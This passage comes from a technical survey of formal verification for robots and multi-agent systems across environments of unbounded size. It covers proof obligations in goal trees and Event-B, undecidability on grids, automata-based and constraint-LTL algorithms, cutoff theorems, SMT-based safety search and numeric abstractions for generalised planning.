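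A prover would also get stuck where the written proof uses facts that aren't in the formulas. For six goals, Mermet and colleagues argue that a variable keeps its value because it occurs nowhere in the subtree, but the obligation doesn't include this fact unless the designer or the generator adds it. In the proof for goal 10, where r1 delivers a piece and returns, they make this argument for *clean* but not for the saved position. r1 walks back to the saved position, which is the right cell only if that position hasn't changed on the way. The saved position doesn't change, but the obligation doesn't include this fact.

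### What to do when a proof fails

Mermet and Simon distinguish three causes of a failed proof. The theorem may be true but unprovable, provable but missed by the prover's strategy, or false because of an error in the specification. They regard the first as very rare in real cases and the last as the most common. Their experiment can't confirm how common specification errors are, since they introduced the error themselves. Such an error may mean that the agent does the wrong thing, or that it does the right thing but one of its conditions is too weak, and these are very different problems for the designer.

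One way to tell these situations apart is to look for numbers that make the obligation's assumptions true and its conclusion false. For the producer, f₀ = f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 2 do this. For r1's sweep, the step from (1, 1) to (1, 2) does. A small grid is often enough, so a program can try all values up to some limit. Here checking small instances is useful even to someone who wants a proof for every size, because one counterexample shows that the obligation is false.

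Next, the designer checks whether the agent can get into that situation. Two producers can get into theirs, so their tree needs a lock. For r1 the situation is impossible, so the condition of goal 26 has to change and not the tree. Running the agent can help here, as it did for the overfull shelf, although failing to reproduce a situation does not prove it impossible. If no numbers make the obligation false, it may be true, and the person can help the prover by suggesting a case distinction or proving an intermediate fact.

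A stronger condition makes the goal above it easier to prove but the goals below it harder. Mermet and Simon describe how a designer can start with a loose condition such as x′ > x and later tighten it to x′ > x + 5 or x′ = x + 10. Both tighter conditions imply the loose one, so proofs that relied on it remain valid. For r1's step, "a neighbouring cell later in the sweep" is too loose. "One cell to the right" is too tight, because r1 couldn't satisfy it at the end of a row or anywhere in the rows that run to the left. The condition that works describes r1's progress in the sweep without naming a direction.

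A proof need not cover the whole agent. Mermet and Simon suggest verifying the parts that matter for safety and leaving others informal, though the result then depends on the informal parts being correct. They still recommend testing what lies outside the model, such as the compiler and the computer that runs the agent.

### Proofs by refinement in Event-B

Event-B, an extension of the B method, divides the work in a similar way. A designer specifies a system, software generates obligations, and a prover tries to prove them. It differs in how the designer builds the specification. Déhais and colleagues explain that B and Event-B rely on refinement, starting from a very abstract description and adding detail in stages, with a proof at each stage that the new description agrees with the last. They compare this to how a goal tree splits a goal into subgoals.

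For the agent in the corridor, for example, the most abstract model has one variable, *arrived*, and one event, which changes it from false to true. The next model adds the agent's position x and two constants without specified values, the target t and the corridor's length n. The original event may now happen only when x = t. Two new events change x. A step to the right is possible when x < t, and a step to the left when x > t.

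The designer then has to prove that:

- every event preserves the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ n;
- the new events leave *arrived* unchanged;
- each new event reduces a variant, here |x − t|;
- while *arrived* is false, at least one event is possible.

The steps can't go on forever and the system can't get stuck, so the agent eventually arrives, provided that one of the possible events always happens. As with a goal tree, the proof covers every n, and the person who writes the model supplies the invariant and the variant.

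Event-B has no built-in notion of an agent. Déhais and colleagues report that existing work on multi-agent systems in Event-B uses ad hoc solutions. A designer therefore has to decide for each system how to represent which variables belong to which agent and what other agents may do between two actions. The schemas for goal trees define this once for all agents.

Liveness properties take extra effort to verify in Event-B. According to Déhais and colleagues, its users generally check them with a model checker, which again limits them to finite models. They name two exceptions: Hoang and Abrial's rules, which prove certain liveness properties with variants, and Hudon and colleagues' Unit-B, an extension that makes liveness part of the method from the start. With the rules based on variants, a person still has to find the variant, such as |x − t|.

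## When verification over all environments can be fully automatic

An algorithm can verify the agent in every corridor at once, so nobody has to think of |x − t|. On rectangular grids, no algorithm can do this for every robot unless the robots are restricted in how they move.

### Robots as automata on graphs

Rubin models an environment as a finite graph whose links carry labels. In a grid, the labels are north, south, east and west. The places have no names, so a robot can't recognise a cell by its coordinates.

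The robot is a finite automaton. Each transition either moves it along a link with a given label or tests something about its current place, such as whether a link leads east. The robot has the same number of internal states on every graph, so it can't store a map or a step count that grows with the environment.

The question is whether a given robot completes its task on every graph in a family. In "explore and halt", the robot must visit every place and then stop, wherever it starts. In "perpetual exploration", it must visit every place infinitely often.

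Model checking settles this easily on a single graph. For example, a robot with ten states on a 5 × 5 grid has only 25 × 10 = 250 combinations of cell and state. The problem is difficult only because the robot must be verified on every graph in the family.

### A robot that computes by walking

On grids, the problem is undecidable because a robot can use its position as memory. The proof starts from two-counter machines, which run a finite program on two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

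A robot that can take single steps and sense walls can imitate any such program:

1. It walks south to the wall and then west to the wall, which takes it to the corner cell (0, 0). Both counters are now zero.
2. Its internal states correspond to the lines of the program.
3. To add one to the first counter, it steps east, and to subtract one, it steps west. For the second counter, it steps north or south.
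4. To test whether the first counter is zero, it checks whether it is at the west wall. For the second, it checks the south wall.
5. If it has to step east or north and a wall is in the way, it enters an overflow state and gives up.

For example, one program sets counter a to 3 and then repeats a loop until a is zero. Each pass subtracts one from a and adds two to b. The robot walks from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and the three passes take it to (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6), where it enters its halting state. This requires seven rows, so on a 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 grid the robot runs into the north wall during the last pass and overflows.

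The program halts if and only if the robot enters its halting state on some grid. If the program halts, it takes finitely many steps, so its counters never exceed some number n, and a grid with n + 1 rows and columns is large enough. Conversely, if the robot enters its halting state on some grid, it never overflowed, so it followed the program exactly and the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether a robot avoids its halting state on every grid could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

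Aminof and colleagues give the argument in this form in their 2016 paper and add that a small change extends it to any non-trivial task. Rubin traces the idea of using a robot's coordinates as counters to Blum and Hewitt's 1967 work.

A program can still detect every incorrect robot by checking one grid after another. If the robot enters the forbidden state on some grid, the search will eventually reach that grid. But no algorithm can confirm every correct robot, so no algorithm can calculate from a robot's program how large a grid one has to check. Nor can any sound proof tool have a proof for every correct robot. If it did, one could search for a proof and for a bad grid at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. This limit applies to all sound proof methods, including goal decomposition trees.

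We can still prove a particular robot correct. *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (2023) proves that one bit of memory is enough for a robot to patrol a grid of any size and number of dimensions. A robot with no memory can patrol only some of the grids that are large in at most one dimension.

Two robots on a line can do the same, since each robot's position can serve as a counter. In Rubin's version, each robot can sense where the other is. The 2015 paper by Aminof and colleagues uses robots that detect only the ends of the line and other robots in the same cell, but it needs nine of them. Two robots hold the counters and one marks zero. Four more run up and down the line, and a counter robot may move only when the correct one of these four collides with it, which keeps the two counters in step. An eighth robot signals that the other counter is zero, and the ninth checks that all of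 them started in the right cells. On a line of n cells, where n is at least 5, the robots can follow a program whose counters never exceed (n − 3)/2. Aminof and colleagues conclude that weakening the robots' sensors is probably not a fruitful way to make the problem decidable.

### Why corridors and trees are different

If we divide a corridor between two cells, a small table captures everything about the right part that affects what a deterministic robot with k states does in the left part. For each state in which the robot may cross to the right, the table lists the state in which it returns, or records that it never does. There are at most (k + 1)ᵏ such tables, which is 9 for two states and 7,776 for five, so any corridor beyond a certain length behaves like some shorter one.

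The same is true of a tree, where a single link separates each branch from the rest. But a cut through a grid crosses as many links as the grid has rows. The robot can use any of these links, so the number of possible tables grows with the grid.

Rubin's algorithm covers many families at once by translating the robot and its task into *monadic second-order logic*. The formulas have variables for places, such as x, and for sets of places, such as Z. The basic formulas express that two places are the same, that a place belongs to a set, or that a link with a given label leads from one place to another. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and can apply "for all" or "there exists" to either kind of variable. "Monadic" means that the sets contain single places, not pairs of places.

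The set variables make it possible to express "reachable in any number of steps". Let R(x, y) mean that y is the cell immediately to the right of x. Then R\*(x, y), which means that one can get from x to y by zero or more steps to the right, is the formula

- ∀Z [(x ∈ Z and Z contains the right neighbour of each of its members) ⇒ y ∈ Z].

The cells reachable from x themselves form such a set, so y must be one of them. L and L\* are defined in the same way for steps to the left.

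#### One task, from robot to verdict

Suppose a robot whose task is to explore and halt walks left to the wall, then right to the other wall, and halts. Its behaviour consists of any number of steps left, a test for the left wall, any number of steps right, and a test for the right wall. By Kleene's theorem, every finite automaton can be described in this way by a regular expression, which is built from sequence, choice and repetition. In the logic, repetition becomes a formula like R\*, choice becomes "or", and a sequence becomes "there is a place where the first part ends and the second begins".

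For this robot, let s be the starting cell, v a cell it has to visit, and a and b the cells where it turns round and where it halts. The requirement is:

- ∀s ∀v ∃a ∃b [first(a) ∧ last(b) ∧ L\*(s, a) ∧ R\*(a, b) ∧ (L\*(s, v) ∨ R\*(a, v))]

Here first(a) means a has no left neighbour, and last(b) means b has no right neighbour. The part with "or" means the robot passes v on its way left or on its way right.

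To decide whether this is true in every corridor, software builds a second automaton that reads a corridor from left to right as a word, with one letter per cell. Each letter records which of the marks s, v, a and b are in its cell.

1. The part in square brackets is true exactly when a is in the first cell and b is in the last. An automaton with a few states can check this, and that each mark occurs once.
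2. For "there exist a and b", the software erases these two marks. The new automaton accepts a corridor if some placement of a and b would have been right. It therefore accepts every corridor with one s and one v, wherever they are.
3. For "for all s and v", the software builds an automaton for the corridors with one s and one v that the previous one rejects. There are none, so the robot completes its task in every corridor.

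The last step is a finite search, because if an automaton with N states accepts any word at all, it accepts one with fewer than N letters.

Now suppose the robot takes at most five steps to the right, like the faulty agent for short corridors. In the formula, "any number of steps right" becomes "at most five", and b no longer has to be the last cell. The automaton in step 3 then accepts corridors in which v is beyond the sixth cell and s is to the left of v. The shortest of these have seven cells, with v in the last and s in any of the other six. These are the six failures found earlier for n = 6, and the algorithm finds them without anyone choosing a length to test.

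#### How far the method reaches

Courcelle's theorem does for many other families what the second automaton does for corridors. It applies to *context-free* families, whose members can be built from small pieces using finitely many rules. A corridor, for instance, is either a single cell or a corridor with one more cell at its end. Rings also form a context-free family, as do trees with a fixed limit on the number of branches. Grids don't, because building a grid piece by piece means keeping track of a whole open edge, which gets longer as the grid grows.

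For one robot on a context-free family, Rubin's translation and Courcelle's theorem together give an algorithm that always answers. One of his applications is the *rotor robot*. The links at each place are numbered, and a robot that arrives by link i leaves by link i + 1, or by the first link if i is the last. This robot was already known to explore every tree, and the algorithm could prove this for any fixed limit on the number of links at a place. No robot explores and halts on all trees of two or more branches per place when the links may be numbered in any way, and for any given robot the algorithm can produce a tree on which it fails.

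Part of Rubin's translation was wrong. His formula describes the set of places a robot visits as the smallest set within which the robot can make its journey. Suppose a robot can go from x to y either directly or with a detour through z. A robot that takes the detour visits all three places, but the formula misses this set because x and y alone are enough for the direct route. Aminof and colleagues point out the error in the 2015 paper and write that a correct formula exists but is more complicated. The corridor formula avoids the problem by considering each cell v separately.

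Full automation can take a great deal of computation. When the software erases marks, the new automaton has to guess where they were. The software has to remove this guessing before it can swap acceptance and rejection, which may turn N states into 2ᴺ. Each further change between "for all" and "there exists" can cause another exponential increase. Ten states may become 1,024, and then 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Rubin notes that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of the general algorithm, even for lines whose cells carry one of two labels.

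Special cases take less computation. Rubin proves that verifying whether deterministic robots explore and halt on trees with a fixed number of branches is ExpTime-complete. This means the problem can be solved in time at most exponential in a polynomial of the size of the robot's program, and no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

### Several robots that take turns

Verifying two robots requires reasoning about which pairs of positions they can reach together. The formula R\* quantifies over sets of places, but the corresponding formula for two robots would have to quantify over sets of pairs, which monadic second-order logic doesn't allow.

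The 2015 paper avoids this problem by limiting how many times the turn passes from one robot to another. During one robot's turn, which may last any number of steps, all the others stand still. Their positions are then fixed, so the formula for a single robot still works, with those positions as extra variables. A run with three changes of turn consists of four stretches, and the full formula joins them with the condition that there are positions where one stretch ends and the next begins. For any fixed number of turns, Courcelle's theorem makes this formula decidable on every context-free family. This holds even if the robots can sense each other's positions and internal states from a distance.

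Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with robots that start at different inner places of a binary tree and have to reach different leaves. Each robot moves to the left child of its starting place and then keeps moving to the right child, but never enters a place that another robot occupies. The algorithm can decide whether this works on all binary trees for a given number of changes of turn, such as ten, but that answer doesn't cover eleven. Also, "for every order of turns, the robots reach their leaves" means only that suitable turn lengths exist for each order. To cover all lengths, one has to state the requirement negatively, for instance that no run leads a robot into a forbidden place.

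In their 2022 article, Aminof and colleagues instead let an agent sense another agent's position, or communicate its own state to another agent, only a bounded number of times. Between these interactions, the agents don't influence each other, so the order of their steps matters much less. Aminof and colleagues also require families of environments that exclude grids, and they prove that dropping either restriction makes the problem undecidable, even for agents with very limited abilities.

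### Grids without exact steps

Yet the same four researchers had published an algorithm in 2016 for grids of unlimited size. The results are compatible because the agents move differently. In the 2022 model, each command has the form "go in direction X" and moves the agent along one link. On a grid, that is exactly one cell, and the two-counter argument depends on this. In the 2016 model, an agent can move east until it has passed a certain wall, until it is level with another agent, or for some unspecified distance, but it has no command for moving exactly one cell.

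Such an agent can't use its position as a counter. If it goes some distance east and later some distance west, it may not end up where it started. It can mark a cell with a beacon and return to it, but a counter has to distinguish any number of values, and the agent has only a fixed number of beacons.

The number of obstacles must also be fixed, because otherwise the agent can count corners. Aminof and colleagues prove this with a city of regular blocks and an agent that can only walk to the next corner. The agent stores one counter as the number of blocks to its west and the other as the number to its south. To add one, it walks along a block and then crosses the street. The proof still works if the blocks and streets have different widths, as long as they line up.

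Under these two restrictions, the grid can be any size. The obstacles must be rectangles or combinations of rectangles, but they can have any size and position. There can be several agents, and each can compare its coordinates with those of every other agent, corner and beacon, even through walls. Neither turns nor sensing needs to be limited.

The algorithm uses *constraint LTL*, which extends linear temporal logic with variables for whole numbers. A formula can compare values at different instants, so □(x < ○x) means that x increases at every step. If v is the x-coordinate of a wall's eastern end, a move past that wall is

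- ○x > v ∧ ○y = y.

The grid length l and the corners of the obstacles are ordinary variables, except that formulas such as □(○l = l) keep them constant during a run. One formula can therefore describe every run of the agents on every grid in the family. The algorithm adds the negation of the task and looks for values that make both true. Any such values give a counterexample, consisting of a grid, an obstacle layout and a run that fails. If there are none, the agents complete their task on every grid.

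The search is possible because formulas in the logic can compare numbers but can't express the distance between them. Three numbers, however large, can be in only 13 different orders, counting ties. A whole number can't decrease forever, so the algorithm must also exclude sequences that would require this. A proof by hand uses a variant for the same purpose.

As printed, the long formula has two slips. It keeps agents off the walls of obstacles, where the model allows them to walk, and it checks only the end points of a move, so an agent could jump over an obstacle. Preventing such jumps requires comparing the whole path with the obstacle's corners.

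One of the paper's examples is a guard who must walk along every edge of every obstacle, for instance to check that all the doors on a campus are locked. The guard leaves a beacon at the left side of the grid and walks right, circling every obstacle on the way and using the beacon to get back to the right height. It then returns to the beacon, moves up to the next obstacle and starts again. The number of internal states it needs grows linearly with the number of obstacles. For any fixed number of separate obstacles, the algorithm can check this guard on all grids at once.

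The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means the algorithm needs memory that grows only polynomially with its input, although it may need exponential time. Aminof and colleagues show that the problem is equally hard for one agent in one tiny environment, so by this measure, verifying infinitely many grids is no harder than verifying one. In a grid with D dimensions and two positions in each, the agent's location can encode the truth values of D statements, and its walk can imitate any run of a system described in ordinary linear temporal logic.

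Real robots measure distances imprecisely. Aminof and colleagues write that the undecidability proof, which relies on counting, can still be adapted to an agent that knows its absolute position up to some error, as with GPS. They leave open the case of an agent that lacks this information and only measures its own steps imprecisely.

### From algorithms to tools

Aminof and colleagues had not implemented their algorithm by 2016. They hoped it would perform acceptably on many natural cases despite its worst-case complexity, but gave no measurements.

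Lukin, Buzdalov and Shalyto carried out verification on a larger scale, with a different method. They took 800 finite-state programs that a genetic algorithm had produced for finding a target in an unknown area with obstacles. The agents have a constant amount of memory and sense obstacles only by touch. The researchers proved 231 of the programs correct. The other 569 may be faulty, or they may be correct but unproved.

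More recent theoretical work on varying layouts mostly concerns processes that stay in one place. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) studies the complexity of checking safety for trees of processes in which each process synchronises with its parent or its children. *Verifying Parameterized Networks Specified by Vertex-Replacement Graph Grammars* (2025) covers networks whose layouts are generated by a grammar, as context-free families are. In both, the graph's links determine which processes can communicate, and processes do not move along them.

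### Which restrictions the cleaning robots meet

The robots r1 and r2, which Mermet and colleagues verified by hand on grids of any size, break nearly every restriction in these results:

| Restriction | Do the cleaning robots meet it? |
|---|---|
| Memory that doesn't grow with the environment | No. r1 stores coordinates and the set *clean*. |
| An environment that the robots can't change | No. r1 removes garbage. |
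| A family without grids | Only if the grid has a single row or column. |
| No exact steps | No. The sweep moves one cell at a time. |
| A bounded number of turns | Only if the number of pieces is bounded, since r2 has to act between deliveries. |

Some of these are easier to repair than others. The sweep doesn't need coordinates, because a robot that senses walls can turn round at the end of each row and remember only its direction. The changing floor is a deeper problem. Rubin notes that a single robot that can read and write in every cell makes the problem undecidable even on a line, because the line then works like the tape of a computer. r1 can't write freely and only removes garbage from the cells it sweeps, so this result doesn't settle whether its case is decidable. But Rubin's algorithm still doesn't apply to r1, because it requires a static environment and r1's environment changes.

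The 2016 method fails for the sweep because r1 must not skip a row. If it can only move down by going "some distance south", no program can guarantee that r1 visits every cell.

The trips to r2 and back, however, fit that method well. r1 can leave a beacon where it found the garbage, move horizontally until it is in r2's column, and then move vertically until it is in r2's row. It can return the same way, using the beacon's column and row instead of r2's. The round trip takes four moves on any grid, whereas the goal tree needs two loops, each with its own variant. The algorithm could verify the trip for every grid size and every pair of positions without anyone supplying the distance as a variant.

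Verification could go further if the number of garbage pieces were fixed at two, as in the study by Bordini and colleagues. A single-cell obstacle blocks nothing in the 2016 model, so it can represent a piece of garbage, and r1's internal state can record which pieces it has already collected. If r1 could sense the direction of each piece from a distance, it would not need to sweep the grid. The algorithm could then cover both robots, any positions of the two pieces, and grids of every size, whereas Spin covered a 5 × 5 grid. However, r1 would no longer have to search for garbage, which is the task that requires exact steps.

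## Replacing infinitely many environments with one finite check

Successful checks by themselves prove nothing about other sizes. The sweeping robot, for example, succeeds with five rows but fails with four. Covering every size with a finite check requires a theorem that connects the cases checked to all the others. Such theorems exist for small groups of agents that behave like large ones, formulas that describe groups of every size at once, and environments that can be reduced to a few numbers.

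### When two robots are enough

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) study systems with any number of identical agents. In their example, each robot runs along its own straight track from position 0. The environment pushes it forward, and the robot can only halt. It should halt in position 2, 3 or 4, but its sensor may be wrong by one position. The robot halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. The sensor reads at most 2 in positions 0 and 1 and at least 3 in position 4, so the robot never halts too early or too late.

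The environment moves the robots in rounds, and each robot that has not halted moves once per round. Kouvaros and Lomuscio check that whenever a robot has halted, it knows that every other robot is in one of positions 2 to 4. A robot "knows" something if it is true in every reachable state of the whole system in which the robot's own state is the same as it is now.

This property concerns two robots at a time, the one that has halted and one other. For systems of this kind, Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the number of robots a property mentions is a cutoff, which here is 2. Their proof turns runs of a large system into runs of a small one and back:

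- **From many robots to two:** Delete all the robots except the two in question. A robot's next state depends only on its own state and action, so the two can still make the same moves. While a deleted robot was moving, they simply stand still.
- **From two robots to many:** Add robots that copy the first one. Whenever it acts alone, each copy does the same immediately afterwards. Some actions require all robots to act together, but the copies have caught up by then, so they never block such an action.

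The copies make the run longer, which could change whether a property that uses the operator ○ ("at the next instant") holds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore exclude the operator. With it, formulas could be used to count the robots, and the problem would be undecidable.

Because the robots are identical, it is also enough to check the property for robots 1 and 2. With 90 robots, an ordinary model checker has to check 8,010 ordered pairs. The experiment shows how much the theorem saves:

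| Robots | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | Under 0.1 s |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18 s |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 s |
| 90 | Unknown | Model not finished after an hour |

With the theorem, the check of two robots settles every number from two upwards.

The theorem requires robots to influence one another only through actions they all take together. Robots that collect garbage from a shared floor don't meet this condition. Suppose one collector finds a cell clean because another has just emptied it. If we delete the second collector from the run, the garbage is still there, and the first can no longer act as it did.

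### Keeping track of a swarm without counting it

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, allow robots to interact with a shared environment as well. Their method tracks the few robots that the property mentions. For the rest, it records only which states have at least one robot in them.

If each robot is either waiting or moving, then for any one robot, the others are all waiting, all moving, or some of each. That makes three possibilities, whether there are ten robots or a million. When a waiting robot starts to move, it may have been the last one waiting, or others may still be waiting. The simplified model doesn't record how many robots are waiting, so it includes both outcomes.

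Every run of a real swarm therefore has a counterpart in the simplified model. If the property holds in the model, it holds for every larger swarm. The converse fails because the model also contains runs that no swarm can produce, and the property may fail only in those. For instance, waiting robots can start to move again and again without ever running out.

In that case, the method looks for a cutoff. For each number c, it tests whether c real robots can imitate everything that the simplified model does with c − 1 tracked robots, and whether any additional robots could always join in the actions that all robots must take together. If the test succeeds, c is a cutoff, and only swarms of up to c robots remain to be checked. Some swarms have no cutoff, so the search may go on forever.

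Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. The robots move on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the eastern edge reappears at the western one. They all start in the same cell, and each chooses a direction at random. A robot is connected if enough others are within radio range, here one cell. It has two modes:

| | Connected | Not connected |
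|---|---|---|
| Forward mode | Keeps going | Turns round and enters coherence mode |
| Coherence mode | Turns left or right at random and enters forward mode | Keeps going |

Each robot must know that it will be connected again and again. The paper counts a robot as connected when it has at least two neighbours, but its results make sense only if a robot counts itself as a neighbour, since otherwise neither robot in a group of two could ever be connected.

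The simplified model failed the requirement, and the test then found a cutoff of 3 in about nine minutes. One robot fails, two succeed and three fail, so given the cutoff, every larger swarm fails too. Direct model checking of seven robots did not finish. Without the theorem, checking only two robots would have wrongly suggested that larger swarms succeed, and checking three would not have shown that all larger swarms fail.

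In the run that fails, two robots go east and the third goes west. After one step the third is two cells behind the pair and out of range, so it turns round. The pair stay connected and never turn, so the third follows them at the same speed and never catches up.

The tool proved this only for a 5 × 5 grid, but the run doesn't depend on that size. On a wrapping grid with N columns, the lone robot is two cells from the others in one direction and N − 2 in the other, so it is out of range whenever N is at least 4. If all the remaining robots go east together, the same run is a counterexample for any swarm of three or more on any such grid. This arithmetic extends a result about the number of robots to the size of the environment. It works only because the result is negative, which means one bad run per grid is enough.

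### Cutoffs for the size of an environment

Copying works for robots because an additional robot can stay out of the others' way. A cutoff for environment size needs a different argument, because a robot travelling to the far end of a corridor has to cross any additional cell.

Sometimes the robot never reaches the extra space. Kouvaros and Lomuscio model a track with eight locations and remark that any number greater than four would make no difference. They don't prove this, but it follows from the halting rule. A robot halts in position 4 at the latest, so anything beyond that position doesn't affect its behaviour.

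A robot that has to visit every cell always reaches any added space, but crossing that space may leave it in the same state as before. For example, if two rows are inserted above the last row of a grid with h rows, where h is at least two, the sweeping robot crosses one new row, steps down and crosses the other in the opposite direction. It then enters the last row in the same column as it would have without them. The new rows are clean and nothing else has changed, so the robot succeeds on h + 2 rows exactly when it succeeds on h. For a given width, checks with one, two and three rows therefore settle every number of rows. A check with five rows alone does not, because it covers only odd numbers.

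For corridors, the automaton method gives a cutoff for any robot with finite memory. The cutoff is the number of states in the automaton that recognises the robot's failures. For grids, no general method exists for robots that move in exact steps. A particular robot may still have a cutoff, as the sweeping robot does, but this has to be proved case by case.

### Searching backwards from an accident

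Cutoffs replace a large system with a small one. One can also keep the number of agents open and calculate with formulas. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, represent the agents by arrays, which are lists of unlimited length. For example, loc[j] is the location of agent j. The formula

- there is a j such that loc[j] = target

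describes every state in which some agent has reached the target, whether there are two agents or two thousand.

The search starts from a formula for the unsafe states. It calculates a formula for the states from which one step can lead to an unsafe state, then for the states one step before those, and so on. The system is unsafe if the search reaches a possible initial state, and safe if a round finds no new states before that happens. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a formula true, carries out both tests.

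A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. Any number of trains share a tunnel controlled by a light. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel. A train may enter only when the light is green. The light turns red when a train enters and green again when it leaves. At the start, all trains are waiting and the light is green. Two trains must never be in the tunnel at once.

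| Round | States found | How they lead to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two trains are in the tunnel | This is the accident |
| 1 | The light is green, one train is in the tunnel and another is waiting | The waiting train enters |
| 2 | The light is green, one train is in the tunnel and another is away | The other train arrives and waits |
| 3 | Nothing new | |

In the last round, the search looks for ways the light could have turned green with a train in the tunnel. Another train must have just left, so two trains were in the tunnel before, which round 0 already covers. Every state found has a train in the tunnel, but the tunnel is always empty at the start, so it is safe for any number of trains.

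No step leads from outside these states into them, so the search has also produced the invariant that at most one train is in the tunnel, and that the light is red whenever one train is in the tunnel and another is elsewhere. Someone writing the proof by hand would have had to think of this invariant.

The full example has two kinds of train, one of which has priority. The tool proved it safe in 6.7 seconds. The proof takes longer when kinds of train are added, but not when more trains of the same kinds are. With four kinds of ordinary train, it took 58 seconds, and with six, the safety formula would have exceeded a limit of the model checker.

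#### When one can trust the answer

The search's reliability depends on which agents act at each step. In what Felli and colleagues call interleaved systems, some agents may act while others that could act stay idle. In concurrent systems, every agent that can act must do so.

| | Answer "safe" | Answer "unsafe" | If the system really is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | Correct | Correct | The search finds this after finitely many rounds |
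| Concurrent | Correct | May be a false alarm | The search finds this after finitely many rounds |

The false alarms occur because every agent must act, but the search can't guarantee that it includes them all. It therefore allows runs in which some agents drop out.

If the system is safe, the search may go on forever, because each round may find new states. Felli and colleagues prove that the search always ends for interleaved systems whose formulas are *local*. Each part of a local formula concerns a single agent, except that a part may state whether two agents are the same. "Agent j is at A and agent k is at A" is local, but "agents j and k are at the same location" is not local, because it compares two agents' variables directly.

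When agents have finitely many states, locality helps because each formula amounts to a list of minimum numbers of agents, such as at least one train in the tunnel and at least one waiting. In any infinite sequence of such lists, some later list has minimums at least as high as those in an earlier one, so it describes no new system states.

In the main example, attacking robots approach a target through waypoint A or B, and a cannon defends it. The cannon can block one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other. If each shot destroys every robot at the waypoint, this defence works against any number of attackers. If a shot is certain to hit only one robot, two that move together can get through, even though the defence would pass a check with a single attacker.

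Snow may also block some of the paths. Felli and colleagues' formulas don't specify which paths are blocked, so one search covers every combination of blocked and open paths. The layout is therefore a parameter, as is the number of agents, though the set of waypoints is fixed.

An array could hold the contents of cells instead of the locations of agents, which would be a step towards grids of any size. However, in this version of the method, formulas can only express whether two positions in an array are the same or different. They can't express that one cell is to the right of another, so they can't describe a robot's move to the next cell. The method also checks only safety, so it could rule out a collision between two cleaning robots but couldn't establish that they ever finish cleaning.

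### Reducing a grid to two numbers

To show that a robot finishes, one can replace the grid with numbers that measure its progress. Consider a robot that always knows where the nearest dirty cell is. Let n be the number of dirty cells and d the distance to the nearest one. The robot follows two rules until n = 0:

- If d > 0, take a step that reduces d.
- If d = 0, clean the cell. This reduces n and may change d in any way.

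The rules don't mention width, height or the position of the garbage. In a run on one grid, the pair (n, d) might go from (2, 3) to (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 0). Cleaning might then change it to (1, 7), which means the robot needs seven more steps to reach the last dirty cell.

The finite model records only whether each number is zero. While garbage remains, the robot is either at a dirty cell or on its way to one, and once the garbage is gone, the robot has finished. An ordinary model checker would reject this model because it allows the robot to stay "on its way" forever. The model omits the fact that d has a definite value and so can't keep falling forever.

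A termination test checks each loop for a number that decreases on at least one step and increases on none. Such a number can decrease only finitely many times, so the test deletes the steps where it decreases and examines the loops that remain. If repeating this removes every loop, the policy terminates.

For the cleaning policy, n falls when the robot cleans and never rises, so the test deletes the cleaning steps. The remaining steps all reduce d, and only cleaning could increase it, so the test deletes these steps too, leaving no loop. In terms of variants, the pair (n, d) falls with every step if we compare n first and d only when n is unchanged.

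Now suppose the robot leaks, so that any step may make another cell dirty. Moving reduces d but may increase n, and cleaning reduces n but may increase d. Because both numbers can rise, the test can't delete anything, and the policy fails. This is the correct result, because a robot that makes a new mess on every trip may never finish.

Research on *generalised planning*, which looks for one plan that solves every instance of a problem, has developed this kind of abstraction. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites 2011 work by Srivastava and co-authors on policies for such numerical problems, and 2018 work by Bonet and Geffner that uses hand-chosen features.

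#### What remains to be proved for a real grid

The test establishes that the rules terminate if the robot can always follow them. Whether it can is a question about actual grids. Someone has to prove that, for every grid in the family:

- whenever d > 0, the robot has a move that reduces d and leaves n unchanged;
- whenever the robot is in a dirty cell, it can clean it, which reduces n;
- nobody else makes cells dirty or otherwise increases n or d.

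On a rectangle without obstacles, the first claim is true, since a step towards a cell on the grid can't leave the grid.

Obstacles can prevent the robot from reducing d, its distance to the garbage. Suppose a 3 × 3 grid has an obstacle in the middle, the robot is in the middle cell of the left column, and the only garbage is in the middle cell of the right column. If d is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, it starts at 2. A step up or down increases d to 3, and the obstacle blocks the step to the right, so the robot is stuck. The abstract policy is the same as before and still passes the test.

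Redefining d as the length of the shortest free path solves this problem. That path has four steps here, and three remain after a step up. But the claim then requires that a free path always exist. A room whose door locks behind the robot would be a *dead end*, which *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) defines as a reachable state from which no goal state can be reached.

The numbers must also suit what the robot can perceive. The robot r1, which Mermet and colleagues verified, learns about garbage only when it enters a cell, so it can't follow a rule about the nearest dirty cell. The useful number for its sweep is the number of cells it has not yet dealt with, which is the variant of its main loop. Choosing numbers for an abstraction is much like looking for a variant.

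Software can sometimes prove that an abstraction fits all the real instances. Stein and colleagues report that Cui, Kuang and Liu showed how to do this in 2023, but only for simple cases, such as clearing a single block in a world of stacked blocks or delivering packages with one vehicle.

### Learned and generated plans for every size

*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) defines a policy as correct for a set of instances if it reaches a goal state from the initial state of every instance. When the set is infinite, testing the policy on instances larger than those used for training can show that it is incorrect, but can't prove that it is correct.

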